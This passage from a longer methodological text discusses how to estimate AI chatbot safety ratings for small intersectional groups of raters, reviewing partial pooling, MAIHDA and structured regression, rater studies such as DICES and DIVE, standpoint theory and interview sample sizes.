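To test which method estimates small cells most accurately, researchers need data with known answers. *Quantitative methods for descriptive intersectional analysis with binary health outcomes* (Mahendran, Lizotte and Bauer, 2022) simulated such data for 192 cells, formed by crossing six characteristics. It used a formula that included interactions to generate a health condition, which affected an average of 3 percent of people in some scenarios and 15 percent in others. The samples had 2,000, 5,000, 50,000 or 200,000 people, and each simulation was repeated 1,000 times.

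They then estimated the prevalence in every cell by seven methods, including raw cell averages, a regression with all interactions, MAIHDA and several kinds of decision tree. For comparison, they included an additive regression, which was wrong by design because it left out the interactions. They measured accuracy by the average distance between the estimated and true prevalence, counting every cell equally whatever its size.

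In the large samples, nearly all of the seven intersectional methods were more accurate than the additive regression. In samples of 2,000 and 5,000 people, MAIHDA was the most accurate of the seven but no more accurate than the additive regression, and the other six were less accurate than both. With 2,000 people, the regression with all interactions often failed to produce an answer, and in one scenario it succeeded in only 17 percent of runs.

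Raw averages did badly in small samples because they varied so much from sample to sample. In the 15 percent condition with 2,000 people, the median variance of the raw cell averages was about 30 times that of the MAIHDA estimates. The raw averages had less bias, but not by enough to make up for their higher variance.

The weight formula also explains why MAIHDA and the additive regression tied. The table applies it to the raters in the earlier example, assuming that t is 5 points and that the auditor knows the additive effects exactly. The errors are in percentage points:

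| Raters in the cell | Typical error of the cell's own average | Typical error of the additive prediction | Typical error with partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.6 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 11.0 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| 39 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 2.2 |

When a group has only one rater, partial pooling is far better than using that rater's own average but hardly better than an estimate that ignores the interaction. Combining the group's average with that estimate helps most at about ten raters, where the two are about equally good.

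The smallest samples in the simulation had about ten people per cell, while the panel of twelve averages one and a half raters per cell. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because each simulated person gave a single yes or no and each rater gives 100 labels. But they don't suggest that MAIHDA would find interactions on the panel that an additive model misses. Mahendran and colleagues acknowledge that their results may depend on how they generated the data, and the additive model would have less of an advantage if interactions were much larger.

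With more people per cell, additive regression and MAIHDA can give quite different estimates. Mahendran and colleagues also estimated high blood pressure in a U.S. health survey with 9,576 people in 60 cells, an average of about 160 each. For Black men aged 60 or over with incomes above the poverty line, the additive regression gave a prevalence of 76.5 percent and MAIHDA gave 65.3 percent. For Hispanic women of the same age with incomes below the line, MAIHDA gave the higher estimate, 60.3 percent against 50.5 percent. Nobody knows the true values, but differences of about 10 points could easily change which group a health service prioritizes.

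### Structured regression

Researchers who evaluate AI systems have developed similar methods. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, start with a system's raw result for each group, such as its accuracy, and fit a regression to those results. The regression has a term for each single characteristic, such as being Hispanic, and a term for each full combination. It can also include other information about the group, such as how often its members were in the hospital in the previous year. The researchers choose the coefficients that minimize

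sum over groups of (prediction − raw result)² / variance of the raw result + λ × (sum of the coefficients' absolute sizes)

The first part pulls predictions toward the raw results, especially those of large groups, whose variance is small. The second part, a lasso penalty, shrinks the coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. If λ is zero, the estimates equal the raw results, and if λ is very large, every group gets the same estimate. Herlihy and colleagues choose a value in between by repeatedly fitting the regression on nine tenths of the data and checking its predictions on the rest.

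They tested the method on records of American diabetes patients. They trained a model to predict which patients would return to the hospital within 30 days, so that a hospital could offer them extra care. They treated 73,988 other admissions as the whole population, which gave them the true result for each of 32 groups defined by race, age and gender. They then drew 20 samples of 5,000 admissions and estimated each group's result from each sample. In a sample of this size, nearly half the groups had fewer than 25 admissions, and there were only six Hispanic women aged 80 or over.

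Structured regression was substantially more accurate than separate averages, and its advantage was largest in groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20 percent narrower but still contained the true value about as often as they should. Two older forms of shrinkage were about as accurate. One was a version of the James-Stein estimator, which pulls every group towards the overall average by the same proportion. The other was empirical Bayes, which uses the weight formula above but, like James-Stein, pulls groups towards a common average. Choosing among the three methods seems to matter much less than using shrinkage at all.

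Herlihy and colleagues also studied speech recognition systems from five companies, using 4,282 audio snippets from 105 Black and white speakers. They found a significant interaction between race and gender when they treated the snippets as independent. The evidence for it disappeared once they averaged each person's snippets first, and an additive model then explained the error rates well. They concluded that they could not tell from the data whether there was an interaction. Shrinkage doesn't correct for counting the same people many times, so the auditor has to correct for that first.

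Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024) address how to find t in *SureMap*. Their model has a separate scale for each axis and each combination of axes, so the effects of sex and age can be large while their interaction is small. They set the scales with a formula that estimates a method's error from the data. Three axes require eight scales, but the panel of twelve has only seven filled cells, so an auditor could not set the scales from that panel alone. Khodak and colleagues also show how to use results from other organizations. Several organizations often buy the same AI system and evaluate it on their own users, and they could share each group's average and size without sharing individual records. Data from even one other organization made the estimates more accurate. Auditors who pooled results from their small panels in this way could learn how large interactions tend to be, which none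 of them could learn alone.

More recent work suggests that pooling helps mainly when researchers have good outside information. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) used survey statisticians' methods for small areas to estimate a language model's accuracy on 34 types of task. They used a tenth of the questions, about 27 per type. The weight formula was the same as for the panel, but the cells were types of task, not groups of people.

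The raw averages had a typical error of 8.2 points, and pulling them towards a common average barely reduced it. The error fell to 5.9 points only after the researchers also used how well earlier models had done on each question and which benchmark each type of task came from. An auditor of a chatbot would need comparable data, such as ratings from an earlier and larger panel, and for most cells no such ratings exist.

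Kawano and colleagues also insist on a probability sample, in which every unit has a known chance of selection. To show why, they sampled from users' ratings of chatbot replies, making rejected replies about twice as likely to appear as others. As the samples grew, the bias persisted and the intervals contained the true value less and less often. Pooling can't correct this kind of bias, so it can't make up for recruiting raters through a single organization.

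### The conflict with intersectional theory

Partial pooling uses additive predictions to fill in estimates for groups with few raters, but intersectional theory began as a criticism of additive thinking. Wu (2021) quotes the psychologist Lisa Bowleg's argument that adding together the effects of being Black, a lesbian and a woman does not describe a Black lesbian woman. Wu argues that additive models miss the actual experience, however sophisticated the method. Szendey (2024), in *Accounting for Intersectional Social Identities*, explains the underlying idea as inseparability, meaning that a Black woman is never a woman without also being Black, so there is no separate "woman effect" for a model to add to a "Black effect."

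The objection is strongest for the smallest cells. On the panel of twelve, the auditor keeps 24 percent of any departure by the white non-disabled men but only 9 percent of a departure by the Black disabled woman. The estimate for Black disabled men is entirely additive. The people Crenshaw was writing about therefore have the least influence on whether the model treats them as a special case. A critic could fairly say the auditor has assumed the answer to the question the audit was meant to investigate.

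Defenders of the method reply that raw averages are worse. Leckie, Bell and Merlo (2025), in *The statistical advantages of Multilevel Analysis of Individual Heterogeneity and Discriminatory Accuracy*, compared MAIHDA estimates with raw averages using formulas and a data set with known population values. The MAIHDA estimates were generally more accurate, and the method was especially valuable when inequalities were subtle or a marginalized group had few members in the data. For patient subgroups in medicine, *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) similarly cites evidence from identical drug trials that shrinkage can predict results more accurately than standard estimates.

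In a 2020 commentary, Lizotte, Mahendran, Churchill and Bauer questioned the meaning of MAIHDA's additive effects and interactions. Evans, Leckie and Merlo defended the method's reliability and economy in *Multilevel versus Single-Level Regression for the Analysis of Multilevel Information*. Two years later, three of the four critics ran the simulation with 192 cells and recommended MAIHDA for estimating small groups, though they still described the interpretation of its terms as contested.

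A method that is more accurate on average can be less accurate for a particular group. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), a study of school test scores, found that heavy pooling increased the error for very small groups when they differed from the students whose scores were borrowed. For the Black disabled woman's cell, with t set at 5 points and the additive effects known, partial pooling has a smaller typical error than her own average only if the true interaction is below about 17 points. If the true standard deviation of interactions is 5 points, fewer than one cell in a thousand exceeds that limit, but if it is 20 points, about two in five do. The auditor can't tell from the panel which standard deviation is right.

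Part of the dispute is therefore about the size of t. If an auditor expects strong interactions and chooses a prior with a large t, the estimate for the Black disabled woman's cell will move towards her own 60 percent. But the estimate will also reflect more of her individual strictness, and the model will still assume that interactions average out to zero across cells. Someone who thinks that people with several marginalized identities usually face extra harm would reject that assumption too.

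Defenders of partial pooling are right about estimation. Suppose a company has to decide which of 200 groups of customers to study first, or a hospital wants the best available estimate of a tool's error rate for each group of patients. Many of the most extreme raw averages will be extreme by chance, so partial pooling will usually produce a better list. It will still miss some small groups with serious problems, but those groups would be hard to find among the false alarms in a list based on raw averages.

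The critics are right about testing the theory. An estimate of 42 percent, close to the additive prediction of 40, is no evidence that Black disabled women judge the chatbot as the additive model predicts. With one rater and t at 5 points, the estimate stays close to the additive prediction whatever her ratings are. If she had called every reply unsafe, the prediction would have risen to about 62 percent, and the estimate would have been less than 4 points above it. Evans and colleagues recommend publishing each cell's size and raw average beside its pooled estimate, and dividing the estimate into its additive part and its interaction. The entry for this cell would show one rater, a raw average of 60 percent, and a pooled estimate of 42 percent, made up of an additive prediction of 40 and an interaction of 2 points. Readers could then see how little of the estimate reflects what was distinctive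 in the one woman's ratings.

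## What rater studies have found about overlapping identities

A pooled estimate for a small cell depends on how large interactions usually are. Twelve raters are too few to show this, but researchers with hundreds have a better chance of estimating it. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2024), in *Intersectionality in AI Safety*, looked for interactions in the judgments of 252 people who rated a chatbot's replies. The paper is the published version of their 2023 preprint, which has fuller tables.

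### Three models of 101,286 ratings

The ratings come from the full DICES dataset (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety). The earlier examples used only 350 of its conversations. According to *DICES Dataset* (2023), much of the earlier safety work had neglected differences between populations. Testers tried to provoke the chatbot in conversations of at most five turns. Raters then answered 16 to 25 safety questions about the chatbot's last reply, and a single "unsafe" answer made the whole rating unsafe. Each of the 1,340 conversations received between 60 and 104 ratings.

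Raters in the United States and India judged 990 of the conversations in two phases. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark that reuses these ratings, counts 173 raters in those phases, balanced by gender and country. In a third phase, only raters in the United States judged the other 350 conversations, and the researchers also balanced this group by race and age. The researchers removed 31 raters as unreliable, partly for disagreeing with others unusually often. They checked those raters' answers by hand, but removing raters for disagreement is risky in an intersectional study, because someone from a small group may disagree often for good reasons.

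In one conversation, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to wait. In the third phase, 36 percent of the 25 white raters called the reply unsafe, compared with 70 percent of the 23 Black raters.

Homan and colleagues compared three kinds of model, each of which adds up a score for every rating. A high score means "unsafe," a middle score means "unsure," and a low score means "safe."

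| Model | What makes up the score |
|---|---|
| Null | rater + conversation + noise |
| Additive | race + gender + age + education + phase + rater + conversation + noise |
| Intersectional | race × (gender + age + education + phase) + rater + conversation + noise |

The "rater" term is each person's own strictness, and the "conversation" term is how bad the reply seems to people in general. The multiplication sign means that the effects of gender, age, education and phase can differ by racial group. Each interaction pairs race with only one other variable, so the model has no term specific to young South Asian women. It also has no term for disability.

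### South Asian and East Asian women

The clearest race-by-gender results concern Asian raters. The coefficients that Homan and colleagues list in the preprint imply the following percentages of "unsafe" ratings, for Millennials with a college education judging a typical conversation in the first phase:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 7 | 10 |
| East Asian | 10 | 3 |
| South Asian | 11 | 30 |

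If gender had made the same difference in every group as it did among white raters, the figure would be about 15 percent for East Asian women and 16 percent for South Asian women. An auditor who compared all women with all men would have averaged two gaps that run in opposite directions.

The paper calls these effects strong, but the evidence for them is uneven. In units of the standard deviation of the noise in the score, the interaction is −0.77 for East Asian women (95 percent interval −1.46 to −0.08) and 0.45 for South Asian women (−0.14 to 1.04, which includes zero). The East Asian category had only 24 raters, men and women together. A rough test based on the published intervals suggests that the gender gap varies across the eight racial categories somewhat more than chance would produce, but not by a clear margin (p is about 0.1). Raters with the same recorded identities differ from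 one another with a standard deviation of 0.81, slightly more than the size of the largest of these race-by-gender interactions.

### Country hidden inside race

The raters lived in two countries, but the model formulas include no term for country. Homan and colleagues included one in earlier, unreported models. They then added "South Asian" to the list of races, and they say the race variable mixes race, ethnicity and nationality.

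The limitations section of the published paper lists 97 South Asian raters, 92 of them in India, but the demographic table lists 46. The 44 raters who didn't report their race may account for much of the difference, but the paper doesn't explain it. On either count, nearly all the South Asian raters must have been in India, while the other groups were mainly American. Race and country are therefore confounded, so their effects can't be separated in these data. The 30 percent for South Asian women may reflect being South Asian, living in India, knowing less about American references in the conversations, or working for a different contractor. Homan and colleagues note that South Asian women disagreed most with other raters on conversations for which they might lack cultural context.

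Researchers would need many South Asian raters in the United States to separate these explanations, but DICES has only five. This problem affects the East Asian result less.

Country does seem to matter in these data. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, reanalyzed the ratings of the 990 conversations along with seven other datasets. They used a long-running international survey of values to group countries into cultural zones. In six of the eight datasets, including the 990 conversations, the model fit the ratings better when it included the rater's zone.

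### What the interactions added

Homan and colleagues report how much of the variation in scores each model accounts for. The middle column covers only the terms for identity and phase, and the last column also includes the terms for individual raters and conversations.

| Model | Identity and phase | All terms |
|---|---|---|
| Null | 0 | 0.588 |
| Additive | 0.281 | 0.604 |
| Intersectional | 0.297 | 0.604 |

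Adding the interactions raised the first figure by 1.6 percentage points and left the total unchanged. The unchanged total is weak evidence against the interactions, because a model with a separate baseline for each rater already accounts for how strict the South Asian women were, even without a term for them as a group. Adding that term mostly relabels individual differences as group differences.

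The more relevant change, from 0.281 to 0.297, is small. The 0.281 also overstates what identity explains, because it includes the phase of data collection, and the third phase used different conversations. A second set of models replaced phase with experts' ratings of how harmful each conversation was and let raters differ in their sensitivity to harm. In these models, adding interactions lowered the share from 0.274 to 0.266.

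Scores for predicting left-out ratings show a similar pattern. The best possible score is zero, and the intersectional model improved on the additive one by 25 points, from −47,374 to −47,349. The null model scored −56,412, but this probably isn't comparable with the other scores, so it can't show how much demographics help. The scores are totals over all ratings, and statistical software normally drops people with missing answers, so the null model was probably fitted to more ratings, including those of the 44 people who gave no race. Homan and colleagues conclude that the intersectional and additive models had "roughly the same predictive power" and defend the intersectional model as a more nuanced description.

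### Ten Indigenous raters

Homan and colleagues report that education was largely unrelated to safety ratings in most groups but clearly linked to them among the ten Indigenous raters, which they call "a striking result." The Indigenous category includes American Indian, Alaska Native, Mexican Indigenous, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander people. They estimate that Indigenous raters with a high-school education or less were 3.12 times as likely as white raters to report content as unsafe, with a 95 percent interval from 0.79 to 15.71.

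The preprint's tables show that 3.12 actually comes from the interaction between being Indigenous and having a high-school education or less, so it measures how much more education mattered among Indigenous raters than among white ones. The published table leaves out the race-by-education interactions. The number is also hard to interpret as "times as likely," because the researchers calculated it by raising e to the power of the coefficient, 1.14. That gives an odds ratio in a logistic model, but they used a probit model, in which the noise follows a bell curve.

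Converted into percentages of "unsafe" ratings, for Millennial men and a typical conversation, the estimates are:

| | College or more | High school or less |
|---|---|---|
| White | 11 | 9 |
| Indigenous | 22 | 60 |

The jump from 22 to 60 percent is large but not well established. If everything else stayed the same, the 60 percent would fall to 13 with the interaction at the bottom of its interval and rise to 97 with it at the top. The data are therefore compatible with less-educated Indigenous raters objecting to fewer conversations than college-educated Indigenous raters, or to almost every conversation.

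The paper gives the interaction a 94 percent probability of being positive and an 88 percent probability of being large. The 88 percent figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the published table also gives a 40 percent probability of a large effect for being both Asian and nonbinary, although the study had only one nonbinary rater. The interval for that combination runs from −3.2 to 3.2, which suggests that the 40 percent comes from the model's starting assumptions and not from the ratings.

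The model also estimated 56 interactions. If none were real, about 11 percent of them, or about six, would still reach a 94 percent probability of pointing one way or the other. Six did, including the education result. The interactions aren't independent, and one of the six, between being East Asian and age, is too strong to dismiss easily, at 99.9 percent. But the education result is no stronger than the best few of 56 chance results would be.

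The paper doesn't report how many of the ten Indigenous raters had a high-school education or less. If the share was the same as among all raters, about a fifth, it would be two people. The interval is also as wide as one would expect if one of the two education groups contained about two Indigenous raters, given the model's estimate of how much individuals differ. Each of them may have rated hundreds of conversations, but, as on the panel of twelve, more ratings can't separate two people's strictness from an effect of their group.

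Another finding about the same ten people is better supported. Their "unsafe" ratings rose from 20 percent for conversations that experts considered benign to 53 percent for extreme ones, while white raters' rose by only 11 points. The interval for this interaction excludes zero. It is narrower because each rater saw both mild and extreme conversations, so a rater who was strict about everything would not produce the effect. The finding still comes from ten people from very different Indigenous communities.

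### Comparing agreement instead of averages

A comparison of averages misses cases in which two groups object equally often but to different replies, so Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework to Assess (Dis)agreement Among Diverse Rater Groups*, the first version of the GRASP paper, compared patterns of agreement. Their main measure is the group association index:

index = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

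Agreement within a group was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of actual disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. A similar formula measured agreement between members and outsiders, and an index divides the first score by the second. An index above 1 means that members agree with one another more than with outsiders. An index below 1 means that they agree more with outsiders, which suggests that the category combines people who have little in common as raters.

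In the third phase of DICES, neither age nor gender produced a significant index by itself. White men had the highest index, 1.26, the only one that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. They chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly 3 to 1, compared with about 2 to 1 for all raters. Asian women had an index of 0.54 and white women 0.75. White raters as a whole had an index of 0.91, which hid the difference between white men and white women.

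Nine of the raters were white men. The permutation test accounts for this small number when estimating how likely the pattern would be by chance, but it can't show that another nine white men would rate the same way. On the panel of twelve, an auditor could calculate the index for only three cells, because measuring agreement within a cell requires at least two people.

### DIVE

For the DIVE (Diverse Intersectional Visual Evaluation) dataset in *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) crossed two genders, three generations and five ethnic groups to make 30 cells, then recruited 23 to 25 people for each cell through an online platform. After they removed low-quality raters, 637 people remained, or about 21 per cell. Each person rated about 50 of the 1,000 AI-generated images, together with their prompts, on a five-point scale, once for harm to themselves and once for harm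 to others.

DIVE's cells are all about the same size, so no group dominates the average, and an analyst who looks only at gender and ethnicity has about 64 people in each combination. That is close to the 77 needed, under the earlier assumptions, to detect a 10-point interaction. However, each cell supplied only about one rating per image. DIVE can therefore show how young Black women rate images in general, but on any particular image about one person again represents them.

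The differences between groups were real but modest. For harm to oneself, a randomly chosen rating from a woman is higher than one from a man with a probability of 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. For Black and white raters, the probability is 0.57. For the youngest and oldest generations, it is 0.503, a difference too small to matter whatever its p-value. The gaps were smaller when people judged harm to others, perhaps because they were trying to describe a common view.

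Rastogi and colleagues also used the group association index. After correction, the only groups that stood out were Black raters as a whole (1.12), Black Millennials (1.30) and Black members of Generation Z (1.39). Generation Z as a whole had an index of 1.04, so an analysis of age alone would have shown little of the pattern.

Comparing DIVE with DICES gives a rough idea of whether such patterns carry over to other raters and material:

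| Group | Index in DICES (chatbot replies) | Index in DIVE (images) |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 1.26 | 1.02 |
| White women | 0.75 | 1.14 |
| Black men | 0.83 | 1.07 |
| Black women | 1.13 | 1.12 |
| Latino men | 1.07 | 0.99 |
| Latina women | 1.20 | 1.03 |

Only the result for Black women is nearly the same in DICES and DIVE. White men showed strong cohesion in DICES but not in DIVE, and the score for white women rose from well below 1 to above it. The tasks differ, and DIVE also recruited in Britain, so this is not strictly a failed replication. But it is a good reason not to treat a group's cohesion on one task as a lasting trait of that group.

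The DIVE researchers also chose images that trained safety raters had disagreed on, so disagreement is probably more common in the dataset than among ordinary images.

### How much identity explains

Other researchers have asked whether a rater's demographics help predict that rater's judgments, and have mostly found that they help very little. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, used 111,780 ratings of online comments by 5,002 Americans. They trained a model with a separate component for each rater, then added components shared by raters of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled raters among the groups. For women, the model's score (an average of its accuracy on toxic and harmless comments, out of 100) was 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with shuffled ones. None of the differences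 between real and shuffled groups was significant.

This test is hard to pass because the model had already learned from each person's own ratings. Like the rater terms in the DICES models, the individual components could capture any information that group membership would have added. The researchers also defined groups by one axis at a time, and they suggest that intersectional groups might have done better.

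In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether a combination of demographic attributes helps a language model predict individual ratings, including those of people absent from its training data. They trained Llama 3 8B on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people in five datasets, one of them the third phase of DICES. The model received each text with the rater's age, gender, race and education, with the rater's ID number, with both, or with neither. For raters who also appeared in the training data, demographics improved the predictions, but the ID number improved them much more, and adding demographics to the ID number gave no further improvement. For new raters, demographics barely helped.

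The researchers found that the earlier improvement came mostly from people whose combination of attributes was unique in the data. Each of their descriptions identified a single person, so the model learned how that person rated rather than how a group did. On the panel of twelve, "Black disabled woman" would also identify one person. The result has limits, since Llama 3 8B is small by current standards, and a rare group may have a real pattern that is impossible to learn from a handful of members.

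*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) examines judgments of sexism in tweets by raters with 56 combinations of gender, age, ethnicity, education and region. It states that demographics explain 8 percent of the variance, but that figure is the share due to noise. The model estimated a variance of 33.72 between tweets, 5.54 between raters and 0.30 between languages. Analysts of a logistic model add a fixed 3.29 for noise, which brings the total to 42.85. Tweets then account for about 79 percent of the total, raters for 13 percent, noise for 8 percent and languages for 1 percent. This calculation leaves out the demographic effects, and the 13 percent is the variance between raters that remains after the model has accounted for their demographics.

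The same study shows how race and place can be hard to separate. The odds of labeling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times as high for Black raters as for white raters, but 0.06 times as high for raters in Africa as for those in Europe. Multiplying the two ratios gives a Black rater in Africa about 0.3 times the odds of a white rater in Europe.

Saakyan and colleagues give the most useful estimate of how much of the variance between raters demographics explain. Their models of eight datasets, including DIVE, first gave each rater and item its own baseline, then added age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. Adding demographics improved the fit in six datasets but reduced the variance between raters by only about 5 percent on average. Cultural zone alone had about the same effect. The models add the demographic effects together and leave out education, so they don't test the finding about Indigenous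 raters.

Raters' values may be more informative about their ratings than their demographic identities are. Maurer and colleagues split the raters of a large international dataset on offensive language into two halves and analyzed each separately. How much raters valued care for others, measured with a moral values questionnaire, was the only characteristic that had a reliable effect by itself in both halves. Some patterns tied to raters' countries appeared in only one half.

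### How a real difference can predict so little

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Suppose the share of replies a rater calls unsafe has a standard deviation of 15 points across raters, as in the earlier calculations, and group membership explains 5 percent of the variance. If there are two groups of equal size, their averages differ by 6.7 points. With panels of 100 people from each group, the stricter group would almost always have the higher average. But a random member of the stricter group would be stricter than a random member of the other only 63 percent of the time. Knowing someone's group would reduce the typical error in predicting that person's share from 15 points to 14.6.

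The ecological fallacy, which gave the 2023 paper its title, is assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. An auditor commits it by assuming that the one Black disabled woman on the panel is typical of her group. The reverse mistake is to conclude that groups don't differ just because group membership is a poor predictor of individual ratings.

The share of variance is also a poor guide to small groups, because it depends on their size. If one group accounts for the whole 5 percent, its average can differ from everyone else's by this much:

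| Group's share of the population | Gap in points |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 6.7 |
| 10 percent | 11.2 |
| 2 percent | 24.0 |

Demographics can therefore explain only 5 percent of the variance even when the difference is very large for a group as small as most intersectional cells. The weighted fairness score of Kearns and colleagues has the same weakness.

Averages over many items can also hide differences. In the additive model of the DICES ratings, Black raters were barely stricter than white raters overall, but the two groups were 34 points apart on the lynching conversation. The researchers chose that conversation as an illustration, so its gap is probably larger than most. Homan and colleagues describe a term that would let racial differences vary between conversations, but none of the models they report includes it.

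Other studies suggest that such differences affect a minority of items. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and found that South Asian, Latino and Black panels would each probably flag 24 to 28 images that a panel of everyone else would pass, out of 450 images related to bias. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that about 10 percent of items would wrongly count as safe if raters from some cultures were missing. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) presents rules that distinguish demographic groups in DICES. The groups differed over whether a chatbot should gently redirect the user, refuse, or give practical advice when faced with misinformation or a high-stakes request. The paper does not claim that identity causes these preferences, and presents the rules as starting points for closer study.

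## What a dozen people can show without statistics

The most direct way to find out why raters disagree is to ask them. So far the panel of twelve has supplied only labels, which couldn't show whether the Black disabled woman's 50 "unsafe" ratings reflected her group or her own strictness. In an interview, the auditor could go through the replies that only she called unsafe. If she says that in many of them the chatbot tells the user to let a carer decide, and that doctors treat her the same way, then her objection concerns how the chatbot treats disabled people. If she says that no machine should give medical advice to anyone, strictness is more likely to be the explanation. Another thousand labels from her would not have provided this evidence, although people can be wrong about their own reasons.

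Using qualitative methods such as interviews, group discussions and close reading, a small panel can discover harms that nobody was looking for and explain how they come about. It can also correct the audit's categories, for example if a deaf rater and a rater with chronic pain, both counted as disabled, object to different replies. None of this requires estimating how many people in a population share a view.

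*WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which people with disabilities reviewed pictures made by AI image generators. They found that the generators tended to show disabled people in wheelchairs, and as lonely, incapable and inactive. Anyone can check a finding like this by looking at the pictures, even if only a few people first noticed the pattern.

### Standpoint theory

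Standpoint theory gives a philosophical reason to start with people at the margins of a society. Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, traces it to Hegel's reflections on what one can know about masters and slaves from the slave's life, and to the Marxist idea of a proletarian standpoint. Feminist thinkers adapted it in the 1970s to relations between women and men.

Harding argues that in a society stratified by race, class or gender, what people do every day limits what they can understand, especially if they are at the top and never examine their own position. In one of her examples, from the sociologist Dorothy Smith, women's work caring for bodies and homes freed men in ruling groups for abstract work, and the better the women did this caring, the less those men recognized it as work. A researcher who starts from women's lives will ask why this work falls to women and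 what follows for the economy and the family, questions that may never occur to someone who starts from the men's lives.

She also argues that ordinary scientific methods are too weak to catch assumptions that a whole research community shares. Rating panels have a similar weakness. If eleven of twelve raters miss a stereotype, their agreement looks like evidence that the reply is safe.

Harding calls the theory a "logic of discovery." In her view, the most objective account has to start from questions that arise in marginalized lives, but starting there is not sufficient. The answers may lie elsewhere, often with the people who make policy. The Black disabled woman on the panel may be the one who asks why the chatbot keeps deferring to carers, but the answer may lie in training data or company instructions that she has never seen.

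Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, calls the central idea of standpoint theory an inversion thesis: people whom others dismiss as uninformed may know some things better than the privileged do, because of what they typically experience. She says that any viable version of the theory must avoid essentialism, which treats a social group as having a fixed nature, and the claim that marginalized people automatically know more or know better. Critics often attribute both views to the theory, and Tilton (2024), in *Woke Excuses for Ignorance*, points out that the second misunderstanding persists.

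Wylie also distinguishes a social location, which is a person's place in a system of power, from a standpoint, which people achieve by thinking critically about how that place affects what they and others know. By this distinction, recruiting a Black disabled woman adds a social location to the panel but doesn't guarantee a standpoint. This is a reason to recruit through a disability rights organization, even though its members may be unrepresentative. Many of them will have compared their experiences with those of other disabled people, which could make them better at recognizing and explaining a harm.

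Wylie discusses an objection from Hekman, a critic of standpoint theory, that its proponents never explain why research that starts from women's lives should be more objective. Wylie replies that the advantage depends on the project and has to be established case by case. This is sensible, but it makes the theory hard to test. If a Black disabled rater misses an obvious stereotype, a defender can always say that she had the social location without the standpoint. An auditor can judge each report by reading the AI system's reply and the rater's explanation, without settling this dispute.

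### The evidence for twelve interviews

Twelve was the most common sample size in Caine's count, and interview researchers have a separate argument for it. *How Many Interviews Are Enough?* (Guest, Bunce and Johnson, 2006) tested how soon a set of interviews reaches saturation, the point at which new themes stop appearing. The study used 60 interviews with female sex workers in Ghana and Nigeria about how women discuss sex and how honestly they report it to researchers. After every six interviews, the researchers counted the new codes, or labels for themes, they had added.

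The first six interviews produced 80 codes and the next six another 20. The remaining 18 interviews in Ghana added only 9, so the first twelve had yielded 92 percent of the codes for that country. Thirty more interviews in Nigeria added 5. But the first interviews were better at revealing common themes than less common ones:

| How often the code came up in all 60 interviews | Number of codes | Found in the first 6 interviews | Found in the first 12 |
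|---|---|---|---|
| Often | 36 | 94 percent | 97 percent |
| Sometimes | 39 | 56 percent | 83 percent |
| Rarely | 39 | 62 percent | 82 percent |

Even 82 percent is probably too high for rare themes, because Guest and colleagues could count only themes that came up in the 60 interviews.

The participants also had a lot in common, and the interviewers asked them all the same questions in the same order. Some of the Nigerian women still needed separate codes. They worked on a college campus and didn't usually call themselves sex workers or their partners clients, so two codes written for the other women didn't fit them. The first twelve interviews could not have shown this because they were all from Ghana.

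Guest and colleagues warn that twelve interviews will probably be too few if the participants are varied or the subject is vague. For comparing groups, they suggest choosing perhaps twelve people per group. The panel's three axes form eight cells, so that would take 96 people, but the largest cells on the panel have three.

Later studies found similar numbers under similar conditions. Hennink and Kaiser (2022), in *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research*, reviewed 23 tests of saturation, 17 of which used real data. The tests with real data generally reached saturation within 9 to 17 interviews or 4 to 8 group discussions, especially when the participants were fairly alike and the aims narrow. The few exceptions, such as research in several countries, needed larger samples. An intersectional panel is closer to these exceptions because the auditor chose its members for their differences.

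Saturation also depends on how finely researchers divide what people say. In *To saturate or not to saturate?*, Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, two psychologists who developed a widely used method of analyzing interviews, treat this as part of a deeper problem. They object that researchers who claim saturation assume the themes are already in the transcripts. Braun and Clarke think researchers create meaning by interpreting what people say, so a new reading is always possible and analysis has no natural end. They add that saturation is almost inevitable if researchers take their themes from the interview questions.

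One of Braun and Clarke's examples is a code called "experimentation" from a study of how African American men seek health care. It covered research studies, "guinea pigs" and teaching hospitals, whether the experiences were real or perceived. An auditor's code called "disability stereotypes" would likewise appear saturated as soon as one rater mentioned pity, even if nobody had mentioned the chatbot's deference to carers. Braun and Clarke also describe a 2017 study that reached saturation of codes after nine interviews. Its researchers needed 16 to 24 interviews to understand the less common abstract ideas, and they never fully understood some of them.

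Braun and Clarke suggest replacing saturation with "information power," a concept from other researchers in which a study needs fewer participants the more relevant information they hold. This suits an audit better than a fixed number does, because it gives an auditor a reason to spend two hours with each of the panel's two Black women instead of twenty minutes with each of twelve people. It doesn't offer a clear stopping point, and Braun and Clarke accept that researchers have to use their judgment.

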